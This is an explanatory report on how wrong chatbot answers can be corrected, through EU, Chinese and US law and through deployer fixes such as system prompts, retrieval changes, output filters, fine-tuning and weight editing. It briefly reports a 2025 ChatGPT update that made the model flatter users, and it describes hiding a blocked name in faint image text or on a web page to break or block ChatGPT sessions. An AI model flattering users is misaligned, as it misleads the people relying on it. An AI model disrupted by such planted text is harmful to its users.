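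These duties apply to the service as a whole, so a county election office can't use them to get one wrong date corrected within days. The Commission can ask what Google does about wrong election answers in general, and its 2024 election guidelines recommend that AI answers draw on official information from electoral authorities. In March 2024 the Commission asked Google, Microsoft and others how they handled AI risks such as invented answers. Two months later it threatened to fine Microsoft for withholding information about Bing's AI features, but it doesn't seem to have done so.

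The DSA also requires companies that host other people's content to let anyone report single items as illegal. Online platforms must give priority to reports from trusted flaggers, which are organisations that a national regulator has recognised for their expertise. An election authority or medical society might qualify, but it could only report illegal content, and stating a wrong deadline or blood test range is legal in most places. The rules were also written for posts, shops and videos, so they fit poorly with an answer that the company's own system has just produced.

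Google's AI Overviews fall under the risk duties as part of Google Search. ChatGPT's position is less settled, even though the EU designated it a very large online search engine in August. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) describes the designation as a first for an AI chatbot.

The designation rests on OpenAI's own count of 159.1 million monthly EU users, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), but that count covers only ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that many conversations never involve a web search, and that the Commission hasn't said whether it will treat those conversations as part of the designated service. They see a case for including them as a "related system", a term from the DSA's risk rules. If that argument fails, the law may cover a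 wrong deadline that ChatGPT found on an old web page but not the same deadline when it came from the model's weights, even though Maria couldn't tell the two apart.

The designation may be most useful for the data it gives researchers. Approved researchers will be able to request OpenAI's internal data to study risks to elections or health, and other researchers will gain a right to data publicly accessible in ChatGPT's interface. AlgorithmWatch is already using this kind of access to study whether AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites. Researchers could make a similar request to learn how many reports of wrong answers a company receives and how long it takes to act on them.

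### Incident reports under the AI Act

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if the incident is widespread or disrupts critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include serious harm to someone's health and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

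General chatbots mostly fall outside Article 73, because the high-risk category depends on the purpose a provider intends. That category includes systems meant to influence how people vote and many medical devices. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT as either, whatever people ask it. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as elections, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

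Article 55 applies to the companies behind the large chatbots. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to comply. Under a voluntary code of practice, the deadline is 10 days after the developer learns that its model was involved in a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the code, and Meta has refused.

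A dangerous dose could trigger these duties only after someone had taken it. A medical society that notices the wrong dose before then has no incident to report under the Act. If the society writes to the developer anyway and a patient is later harmed, the letter could make it hard for the developer to claim that it didn't know.

The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, which can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission can respond by demanding documents, testing the model and, ultimately, restricting it or taking it off the market. A model that recommends lethal doses in many languages is more likely to meet that threshold than one that gets a single county's deadline wrong. The panel decides whether to send an alert, so a society would have to persuade it to do so. No alert about factual errors seems to be public.

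Individuals can also complain to a national authority under the Act. The Munich court decided that this doesn't replace an ordinary lawsuit.

### China's duty to handle complaints

China is the only jurisdiction discussed here that requires AI companies to run a complaint system that covers their AI's answers in general. Its interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require anyone who offers one to the public to provide an easy way to complain, to publish the procedure and the response time, and to tell people the result. Most complaint routes that American companies offer lack the last two.

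Correction duties depend on the type of content. When a provider discovers illegal content, it must stop generating it, retrain or otherwise adjust the model, and report it to the authorities. The banned categories include "false and harmful information", which could cover a dangerous error about a drug dose and perhaps a wrong date. People can also ask providers to correct their personal information. Providers must act promptly, but the measures set no deadline. A draft from April 2023 gave them three months to retrain a model so that it wouldn't repeat a reported answer, but the final text dropped that limit.

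The Chinese state also decides what counts as false and harmful, so a duty that helps a hospital get a wrong dose corrected can also be used to remove an accurate account of a protest.

### Defamation suits in the United States

American law gives people no general right to have a false statement corrected. A person defamed by a chatbot can sue for damages, but courts are reluctant to order anyone to publish or withdraw speech. The suits so far are useful mainly as evidence about warnings and complaints.

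Mark Walters, a radio host, lost the first AI defamation suit to reach judgment. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit about guns, and after several failed attempts it produced a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzlement. Walters had nothing to do with that lawsuit. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three grounds, each sufficient on its own, according to Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. The first was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the summary as fact. On this point, Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) stresses that ChatGPT had warned it could be wrong and that the journalist admitted he didn't believe the summary. The other two grounds were that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss.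 Georgia law also barred him from punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

The second ground is the hardest for public figures like Walters. They have to prove actual malice, which means the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. OpenAI knew that ChatGPT made mistakes, but Walters had no evidence that anyone there knew about this one.

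Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025, saying that its chatbot had falsely placed him at the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol and kept producing false claims for months after he complained. Meta settled that August and made him an adviser on political bias in its AI. The company didn't publish the financial terms, and a settlement sets no legal precedent. Meta had also tried to use a name filter to stop its chatbot from discussing him at all.

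Starbuck's suit against Google has gone further. Delaware Superior Court's *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) recounts his version of events. In December 2023 he posted on X that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, had falsely linked him to a white supremacist, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. Ten weeks later she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. His lawyers sent Google's legal department two notices in the summer of 2025. He then recorded 22 more false statements between 14 August and 17 October, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google hasn't argued that any of these statements is true.

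On 24 July 2026 the court refused to dismiss the case. Google had relied on the Georgia ruling, but the judge noted that Walters lost after both sides had exchanged evidence, while this case had barely begun. She also held that Starbuck's earlier complaints could support a finding of actual malice, since Google might have known about the false statements and done nothing. This matters to anyone who reports an error, because a dated report can help show that the company knew about it.

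The ruling doesn't establish that any of this happened, because at this stage a Delaware court asks only whether the claims are possible. The court even let stand the allegation that Google's AI had shown false statements to 2,843,917 people, a number that came from the AI itself. Chatbots are unreliable sources about their own logs, so Starbuck will need better evidence later. More than two and a half years after his first complaint, no court has ordered Google to change an answer about him.

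Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have the strongest case. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the company's salespeople noticed customers cancelling contracts late in 2024. The customers had read a false claim on Google that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive sales practices. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained the error.

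The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers the case much stronger than earlier ones, because the company suing Google doesn't appear to be a public figure and can point to lost sales. The company puts its losses for 2024 alone at $24.7 million. It sued in March 2025, and the two sides spent much of the following year arguing over which court should hear the case. In January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's state court because Google had asked for the transfer too late. There seems to have been no decision on the false statements since then, and Google doesn't appear to have explained what it changed.

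American companies usually have another defence, Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*, argue that it doesn't cover text an AI system generates. American appeal courts haven't settled the question, but the Munich court took a similar view of EU law.

### Letters from attorneys general and Congress

State attorneys general can bring a case even if no one has been injured. They enforce consumer protection laws, which ban deceptive business practices, and can demand documents, ask a court for an injunction and seek penalties. In principle, they could act on a wrong deadline or dose given by an AI system before it hurts anyone.

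In practice, state attorneys general have mostly written letters. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). After several deaths, they were mainly concerned about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions. But the copy of the letter from the Iowa Attorney General also lists poisoning among the harms, and some of the demands could apply to any dangerous error. The attorneys general wanted recall procedures. According to the technology site 9to5Mac, they also wanted companies to publish logs of harmful outputs with response times and to notify users who had seen misleading content. Such logs would give outsiders the response times they now have to piece together from news stories.

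The attorneys general asked for commitments by 16 January 2026. The companies' replies don't seem to be public, so it's hard to know what the letter changed. Meta settled with 52 attorneys general over its social media platforms in August. In *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, Whitford and Miller (2026) expected AI companies to be the next target.

In an earlier case under consumer law, the attorney general of Texas settled in 2024 with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI summaries of patient records to hospitals and advertised an extremely low rate of serious errors. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to be more open about its product's accuracy. The state's complaint was about the advertising. A company that warns its users about mistakes, as all the big chatbot companies do, is harder to accuse of deceiving them.

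Officials can also use the same laws to pursue complaints about opinions. Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, as described in the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*. Such a ranking is an opinion, so no one can correct it as a factual error, and the US Constitution limits what officials can do about opinions they dislike.

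In May 2026, two members of Congress asked AI companies how they find and correct inaccurate answers about elections, and gave them 30 days to reply (Lawler and Gottheimer, *Joint Letter to AI Companies on Election*, 2026). MeriTalk (2026) reports that the letter went to seven chief executives. Two members can't compel an answer on their own, since only a committee or a chamber of Congress can issue a subpoena.

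### Three errors tested

The table shows how each power applies to a false accusation of a crime, a wrong voter registration deadline and a dangerous dose of medicine. Each error is assumed to occur where the law applies, so the deadline in the European rows is for a European election.

| Power | False crime | Wrong deadline | Dangerous dose | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Correction or erasure | No | No | One month for the company; complaints have stayed open for over a year |
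| German injunction | Ban on repeating the claim | No | Probably not, unless it harms a business | 115 days in Munich |
| DSA risk duties | Only as part of a wider risk | Only as part of a wider risk | Only as part of a wider risk | No deadline for a single answer |
| AI Act incident reports | Possibly, as a breach of rights | Unlikely | Yes, after serious harm | 10 to 15 days under the code, for a report and not a correction |
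| China's interim measures | Complaint and correction | Complaint; correction if "false and harmful" | Complaint; correction if "false and harmful" | "Promptly" |
| California's correction right | Request for correction | No | No | 45 to 90 days |
| US defamation law | Damages | No | No | Over a year, with no award so far |
| US state consumer law | Possible, untested | Possible, untested | Possible, untested | No deadline |

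The false crime has the most remedies, though a person may need a lawyer and a lot of patience to use them.

There are few legal ways to demand that a dangerous dose in a chatbot's answers be corrected until someone is injured, and even then compensation is uncertain. EU product liability rules that start to apply on 9 December 2026 treat software as a product, so a patient could argue that a chatbot that gives a wrong dose is defective. But the new rules don't cover information alone, and the EU's highest court rejected a similar claim in 2021. An Austrian newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

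No country except perhaps China offers a dependable remedy for the wrong voting deadline. The error defames nobody and contains no personal data, and a court could not put a monetary value on a lost vote. Some American states ban false information about voting. Minnesota's law even allows the attorney general or a county attorney to seek an injunction, but only against someone who knows the information is false and intends to keep people from voting. A company whose chatbot repeats a deadline from an old newspaper guide has no such intention, even after the clerk tells it that the deadline is wrong.

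Incomplete answers are even harder to challenge under these laws. A reply that gives Maria the right date but leaves out the rule about receipt breaks none of them on its own, and States United found far more omissions than false statements.

Even if the clerk had the Munich publisher's rights and a court that worked equally fast, the injunction would come too late. If she made a formal complaint on 15 October, she would get the injunction on 7 February, more than three months after the election.

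## How deployers change an answer, and how each method fails

If the company behind ExampleChat accepts the clerk's report, its engineers have eight main ways to change the answer Maria reads. The quickest take hours but leave the error in place for other phrasings of the question or in other products. Changes to the model itself can reach everyone who uses it, but they usually take weeks or months and can make correct answers wrong.

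ExampleChat is the invented app from the clerk's sample report. Suppose it gives the wrong date for two reasons. When it searches, it sometimes reads the newspaper's old guide, and when it doesn't, the model's weights sometimes produce the old 30-day rule. Also suppose the county library runs its own chatbot on the same model through an API. The table shows the likely result of each method. The speeds are estimates, based where possible on the cases below.

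| Method | Speed | Clerk's exact question | "I just moved here, how do I vote?" | Question in Spanish | Library's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off answers | Hours | No answer | Sometimes wrong | Sometimes wrong | Sometimes wrong |
| Banner or link | Hours to days | Sometimes wrong, beside a good link | The same, if the banner appears | The same, if the banner appears | Sometimes wrong |
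| System prompt line | Same day | Usually right | Usually right | Usually right | Sometimes wrong |
| Change to retrieval | Hours to days | Right if the app searches and follows the page | Less reliable | Depends on the Spanish pages | Right only if it shares the search tool |
| Output filter | Hours to days | Old date blocked, with some right answers | Wrong if worded differently | Wrong unless the filter covers Spanish | Sometimes wrong |
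| Fine-tuning | Weeks | Usually right | Uncertain | Uncertain | Unchanged until the library switches version |
| Editing the weights | Hours, plus testing | Often right | Often wrong | Probably wrong | Unchanged until the library switches version |
| Next training run | Months or more | Probably right, after the election | Probably right, after the election | Probably right, after the election | Unchanged until the library switches model |

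### Switching answers off

A deployer can keep a list of query patterns and show no AI answer when a question matches one. Google probably did this with its liver test summaries. The change takes only hours because nobody has to alter the model or find out why it was wrong.

A narrow pattern misses rewordings. If the engineers block the clerk's exact question, a voter who types "last day to sign up to vote Harrison" can still get 4 October. A broad pattern, such as any question with "register" and "vote" in it, also blocks correct answers for every other county. Losing an answer does less harm in a search engine, where the ordinary links remain and one of them may be the county's website, than in a chatbot, where Maria gets only a refusal.

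### Adding a banner or link

A banner appears when software detects a particular subject, and it needs separate work for each country. Anthropic introduced its election banners in 2024, and in April 2026 it was still planning one for Brazil. The library would have to build its own banner.

The banner leaves the wrong answer in place, which is a particular problem with deadlines. If Maria reads on 14 October that registration closed on the 4th, a link offering help with registration will look useless to her.

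### Adding a line to the system prompt

Engineers can also write the correct fact into the system prompt. Anthropic does this in the prompts it publishes for its apps. *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) includes a line that directs people with eating disorders to another helpline instead of NEDA's, which has closed. The line is missing from the January 2026 version and present in October's. The prompt also states that Donald Trump won the 2024 election. Anthropic considers the model's knowledge reliable to the end of January 2025, nearly three months after that election, so the line may have been added because the training text contained too little about the result.

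Changing the system prompt is fast. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company concluded on a Sunday that something was wrong and changed the system prompt late that night. Restoring the previous model, which began on Monday, took about 24 hours.

In principle, a line in the prompt covers every phrasing and language in the app. It doesn't cover the library, because changes to the prompts for Anthropic's apps don't apply to the API, according to Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026). Each model also needs its own copy of the line. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) repeats the helpline correction almost word for word, and if an engineer forgot to copy it into one model's prompt, that model would still make the error.

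The main limit on corrections in the system prompt is space. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, and listing all their election rules would lengthen every conversation, including those unrelated to elections. When France called a snap election in 2024, after the April knowledge cutoff of Anthropic's model, Anthropic used the system prompt and the app's interface to explain the cutoff more clearly. Such a notice can cover every election, but it doesn't give users the correct date.

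A correction in the prompt can also give way when the user disputes it, as Maria might well do by writing, "My neighbour says it was the 4th." *SAKE* (2025) tested an instruction to imagine that a new fact was true, followed by a user who cast doubt on it or insisted on the old answer, and found the method vulnerable to both. The test included GPT-2 XL, which is very old by current standards, so the effect is probably weaker in today's chatbots.

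### Changing what the system retrieves

When an answer is based on the newspaper's guide, the obvious remedy is to change the model's sources. Engineers can refresh the search index to include the county's current page. They can also re-rank the results to put official sites first, or pin a page so that the model always receives it for a given subject. Supplying the model with official data works similarly. These changes take hours or days and cover every question that triggers a search.

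Retrieval methods fail when the sources disagree. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that retrieval returns contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions, even when the question is clear. It also cites evidence that leading models often ignore the contradiction and answer too confidently.

A model can trust a retrieved page too much or too little. In May 2024 Google's search summaries included advice to put glue in pizza sauce, taken from a joke on a forum. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) uses the case to show that an answer can be faithful to its source and still absurd. The opposite error is to stick to the training text when the retrieved page is right. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models do worse when a passage contradicts what they learned in training, even when told to rely only on the passage.

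A fixed rule about which source to prefer doesn't solve this. *Don't Pick a Winner* kept each question the same and changed only the context, which was right, wrong, missing or mixed. Each of the thirteen methods it tested did well with right contexts or with wrong ones, but not both. A rule that favours retrieved pages would help Maria when the system retrieves the county's page, but hurt her when it retrieves the newspaper's.

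*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) gives the clearest figure on how often supplied documents lead a model to a wrong answer. Anand took facts that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gets right without any documents, and gave it three documents for each: one correct, one outdated and one written to mislead. The model then answered only 59% correctly. The test was deliberately harsh, and nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for the large commercial chatbots.

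Software can look for contradictions before the model answers. The detector in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) caught about 85% of them, even when the contradiction was among five claims that agreed. But in that setting it also raised false alarms on 56 of 300 consistent passages, up from 22 for single claims. That would be acceptable if an alarm only triggered a second search, but not if it triggered a refusal.

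For Maria's deadline, the engineers should therefore pin the county's page and remove the newspaper's guide from the results. Spanish speakers may still get the old date if the county hasn't updated its Spanish page. The app will also sometimes give the old date when it doesn't search.

### Filtering the output

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users found that the chatbot broke off any conversation in which the name "David Mayer" came up, because of a crude output filter. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

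The practice may have begun with Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely stated that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements within the 28 days he had given it. Turley, an American law professor, complained publicly the same month. According to 404 Media's *not just david mayer chatgpt breaks when asked about two law professors*, ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him, set on a trip that never took place.

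OpenAI said one of its tools had blocked Mayer's name by mistake, and it lifted that block but didn't explain the others. Ars Technica infers that those followed complaints. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* suggests that OpenAI met one man's deletion request by blocking his name, but says any explanation of the list is speculation. Legal action didn't always lead to a block, since Mark Walters, the radio host who sued over an invented embezzlement claim, could still appear in answers.

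The filter stopped ChatGPT from repeating the false story about Hood, but it also blocked every true statement about him and about anyone who shared his name. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't have asked for help with a class list. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that putting Mayer's name in faint type in an image could end a stranger's session. A website could have used a blocked name in the same way to keep ChatGPT from reading its pages.

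Yet the block was also too narrow, because it didn't apply to the API. Another company's product could still have repeated the false claims.

A filter for Maria's error would have both problems. Suppose it blocks any answer that contains "Harrison County" and "4 October". It would block a correct reply that the deadline used to be 4 October and is now the 19th. It could also block the right date for a Harrison County in a state that still closes registration 30 days before the election. It would miss wrong answers that gave the deadline as "10/4", "el 4 de octubre" or "30 days before election day".

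### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, either on examples of good answers or with a reward for answers that score well. It changes the weights, so it can change answers in every product that uses the new version. The library may have to switch to that version, since developers often keep old ones available.

According to OpenAI's account of the flattery problem, the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, or about one every ten weeks. Each update combined many small changes and went through automated tests, expert trials and a limited release. A fix for Maria's deadline would have to wait for the next update unless the company made an exception.

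The main danger is a side effect that nobody tested for. OpenAI's April 2025 update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The clerk's thumbs-down carries a similar risk if it is used in training. The click doesn't indicate the right date, and a model trained to please its users may also become more willing to agree with Maria's neighbour.

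Repeated small corrections are risky too. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) tested correcting medical facts with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. LoRA worked well for one correction, but accuracy was close to zero after 50 to 100 corrections in a row.

### Editing a fact in the weights

Researchers have also tried to change a single fact by editing a model's weights directly. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known early method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

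The researchers first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and scrambled the numbers that represent the subject, which made the model less likely to answer "Seattle". Then they restored one internal state at a time to see which brought the answer back. Over 1,000 facts, the most important components were the feed-forward layers in the middle of the model, at the last piece of the subject's name. Restoring their contribution there raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention, the part that moves information between words.

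A feed-forward layer contains two matrices, or grids of weights. The first turns the text so far into a key, a list of numbers that stands for a subject such as Harrison County. The second turns the key into a value, a list of numbers that carries what the model has learned about the subject. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix, *W*, as a store. If *K* holds all the keys side by side and *V* holds their values, then

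*WK* ≈ *V*.

To change Maria's deadline, ROME needs one new pair:

- The key *k* stands for "Harrison County". ROME places the name after 50 short random texts, reads the key each time and takes the average.
- The value *v* has to produce the new date. ROME adjusts *v* until the model completes a sentence about the deadline with "19 October". A penalty keeps its completions of "Harrison County is a" close to what they were.

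ROME then looks for a new matrix *Ŵ* that turns *k* into exactly *v* and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible. The solution is

*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*).

Here *C* = *KK*ᵀ measures how the numbers in ordinary keys vary together. Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. *C*⁻¹ is its inverse, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. *Wk* is the old value, so Λ is the new value minus the old one, divided by a single number. The added part is a column times a row, which is called a rank-one matrix. Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k* cancels the division and leaves *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*) = *v*, the intended new value.

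The same formula shows what happens to any other key *x*:

*Ŵx* = *Wx* + *s*(*v* − *Wk*), with *s* = (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*x* / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*).

The number *s* is 1 for the edited subject and should be near 0 for an unrelated one. But the other seven Harrison Counties share the name, so their keys are probably very similar and *s* is probably close to 1. An edit under "Harrison County" could therefore give all eight the same deadline. A question in Spanish may still get the old date, because "Condado de Harrison" ends in a different word and its key may differ too much for the edit to take effect.

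ROME changes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands together and spreads the change over several layers. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, write its goal as finding the *Ŵ* that minimises

‖*ŴK*₁ − *V*₁‖² + λ‖*ŴK*₀ − *WK*₀‖².

*K*₁ and *V*₁ are the keys and values of all the edits, and *K*₀ holds the keys of facts that should stay the same. The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared entries, so the first term is the error on the new facts and the second is the damage to the old ones. The number λ sets how much the damage counts. ROME requires an exact match for its one fact, whereas MEMIT allows approximate matches so that it can fit many facts together.

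MEMIT could handle about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) took 3.6 to 9 hours to make 10,000 edits, depending on the model. At that rate, editing in one deadline for each American county would take one to three hours. But an edit works in only one direction, so "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits.

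### What later tests of editing found

Early papers on model editing reported success rates of about 96%, but the tests were too easy. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that testers fed the model the correct answer piece by piece while it was answering. For Maria's date, the model would only have to add "October" after the tester supplied "19". The testers also cut off the output at the length of the right answer, which hid any mistakes that followed.

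When Yang and colleagues let a Llama 2 model answer normally, six editing methods fixed an average of 38.5% of the questions it had previously got wrong. One method almost never worked, which lowered the average a little. Among the best methods, ROME fixed 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%. After 1,000 edits in a row, the average success rate fell to about 10%.

Editing a fact in a model rarely corrects the facts that follow from it. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaEdit, a newer method designed to protect unrelated knowledge, in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. After a long series of edits, a Llama 3.1 model scored 69.5% on the edited questions, 55.5% on rewordings, and 8.6% on questions whose answers follow from the edited fact. Maria's next question is likely to be of that last kind, such as "Have I missed it?"

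Models that write out their reasoning before they answer are harder still to edit. In one such model, AlphaEdit scored 46% on the edited questions. Ren and colleagues observed that the reasoning often returned to the outdated fact. A simple method that looked up the new fact without changing the weights scored 90% on the same questions and 45% on questions about what the new fact implies, but unlike editing, it made answers slower.

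Newer methods work for more successive edits, but they still get worse as edits accumulate. The method in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) scored 67.3% on a Llama model after 20 successive edits and 59.2% after 40. Results for AlphaEdit conflict. Ren and colleagues found it fairly stable, but in Anand's test a Qwen model did no better than guessing on a multiple-choice exam after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits. Ren and colleagues also found that AlphaEdit is sensitive to the model and settings, which probably explains much of the difference.

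Ordinary conversation can also undo an edit. In tests by Park and colleagues, MEMIT's edits worked about 91% of the time when the question stood alone, but only 69% when the sentence before it contained a word closely linked to the old answer. Such a sentence lowered the rate more when it came from the user than when the model had produced it. If Maria first mentions that her sister registered a month ahead, the model may give the old rule again.

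Anand found damage that the usual tests miss. After 1,000 edits, he repeated his test with the three competing documents on facts he had never edited. Accuracy fell from 59% to 45% with MEMIT, and to 47% with a gentle form of LoRA that had left the model's exam score unchanged. A deployer that edited a thousand deadlines could therefore make its app worse at using the correct pages for the deadlines it hadn't edited.

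Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the larger models may tolerate edits better. But no large deployer seems to have announced that it corrects its chatbot this way, and these results give deployers little reason to do so.

### Correcting the next training run

The developer can remove bad pages from its training text, add the new law and train another model. This method has the widest reach because the right rule can then influence answers in any phrasing or language, without a search or a special instruction.

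It is also the slowest method. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a version date of 1 October 2025, but Anthropic considers its knowledge reliable only to the end of January 2025, eight months earlier. Anthropic was still updating the model's system prompt in November 2026, so people were using the model about 21 months after its reliable knowledge ended. Without a search, it might not know about a law passed in the spring of 2025.

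Even a later training cutoff may not fix the error, as the chatbots' mistakes about Nevada's 2019 law suggest. Pages with Maria's old 30-day rule will probably outnumber pages with the new one for years, so the developer may need to give the official source more weight.

### A fast refusal or a slower right answer

Deployers often choose a refusal because it ends the complaint quickly. Whether it helps voters depends on how often the answer is wrong and what the refusal contains. In the clerk's test, 3 of 50 answers gave the wrong date. Let *w* be the harm from a wrong answer and *r* the harm from a refusal. If 50 voters ask, answering does harm of 3*w* and refusing does harm of 50*r*. Refusal is better only if *w* is more than about 17 times *r*. (The 31 answers that left out the rule about receipt strengthen the case for refusing, but most of those voters would still register in time.)

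If the refusal includes the clerk's phone number and a link to the county's page, *r* may be a minute of Maria's time, and refusing is clearly better. If the refusal is only an error message, she may give up, and *r* could be nearly as large as *w*.

Anthropic's prompt for Haiku 4.5 uses a compromise for children's medicines. The model may state a child's dose only if the product's label is in the conversation, either from a search or from the user. Otherwise it should send the parent to a pharmacist or doctor. ExampleChat could likewise give deadlines only from the election office's page, and refuse only when it couldn't find that page.

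To correct a single date, the deployer can add a line to the system prompt on the day of the report, remove the old guide from its search results that week, and test whether both changes worked. Refusing to answer makes more sense when the answers for hundreds of counties are wrong at once, or when experts dispute the right answer, as they do with some blood tests. The refusal should have an end date, because nobody complains about an answer that no longer appears. ChatGPT was still refusing to discuss Brian Hood about 20 months after OpenAI agreed to filter the false story about him.

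## Checking that a correction holds

Suppose the company behind ExampleChat tells the clerk on 16 October that it has corrected Maria's deadline. The clerk should accept the fix only after a wider test than the one that exposed the error, because many patches work only for some phrasings, languages or products. She also has to repeat the test, because in both 2024 and 2026 researchers saw AI products change how they handled election questions within weeks or months, with little or no explanation.

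### The acceptance test

The clerk writes down her questions and what counts as a failure before she starts, so that she isn't tempted to accept an answer that is only nearly right.

| Check | Example | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reported question, 50 runs | "What is the deadline to register to vote in Harrison County?" in the same app, with the same settings | Any wrong date |
| Rewordings | "When's the last day I can sign up to vote in Harrison County?" | Any wrong date |
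| Abbreviations and typing errors | "voter reg deadline harrison co" | Any wrong date |
| Other languages | The question as Spanish speakers in the county would ask it | Any wrong date |
| Other locations | The same question from a neighbouring state, or about another state's Harrison County | One county's date given for another |
| Follow-up questions | "Have I missed it?" or "Are you sure? My neighbour says it was the 4th." | The app returns to the old date |
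| The deployer's other products | Its website, search summaries and voice assistant | Any wrong date |
| Nearby questions | "Where do I vote in Harrison County?" | A refusal or a new error |

If the error still appears 6% of the time, as it did in her first test, running the reported question fifty times is very likely to reveal it at least once.

Google's liver test summaries would have failed the third check, because The Independent could still bring them up with an abbreviated search. They might also have failed the seventh. After the summaries for abbreviated searches were gone too, Google still offered to put the same questions to AI Mode, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*.

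The clerk can borrow follow-ups from *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025). Its experiments follow a model's answer with "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong", and then with a reworded version of the question.

The last check is for suppression. ExampleChat could pass the first seven by refusing every question about registration, but then nobody would get the right date.

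If a check fails, she should send the company some of the failed questions and withhold the rest. If the company had all of them, it could block those exact phrases, as Google probably did with its second list of liver searches, and her next test would find no errors.

### How much wording and language matter

A good average score can hide a lot of inconsistency. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, asking each question in several wordings with the same meaning and turning off the models' random choice of words. On short factual questions, GPT-4.1 was right 38.3% of the time with the original wording and 38.4% of the time when scored by its most common result across all the wordings. Those two results differed for 14% of the questions, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. For 30% of the questions,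 at least two wordings led to different results.

GPT-4.1 is now an old model. In one family of models that Faghih and colleagues tested at several sizes, the larger models were more consistent, as were models that reasoned before answering. Today's chatbots are therefore probably more consistent than GPT-4.1, although web search adds variation.

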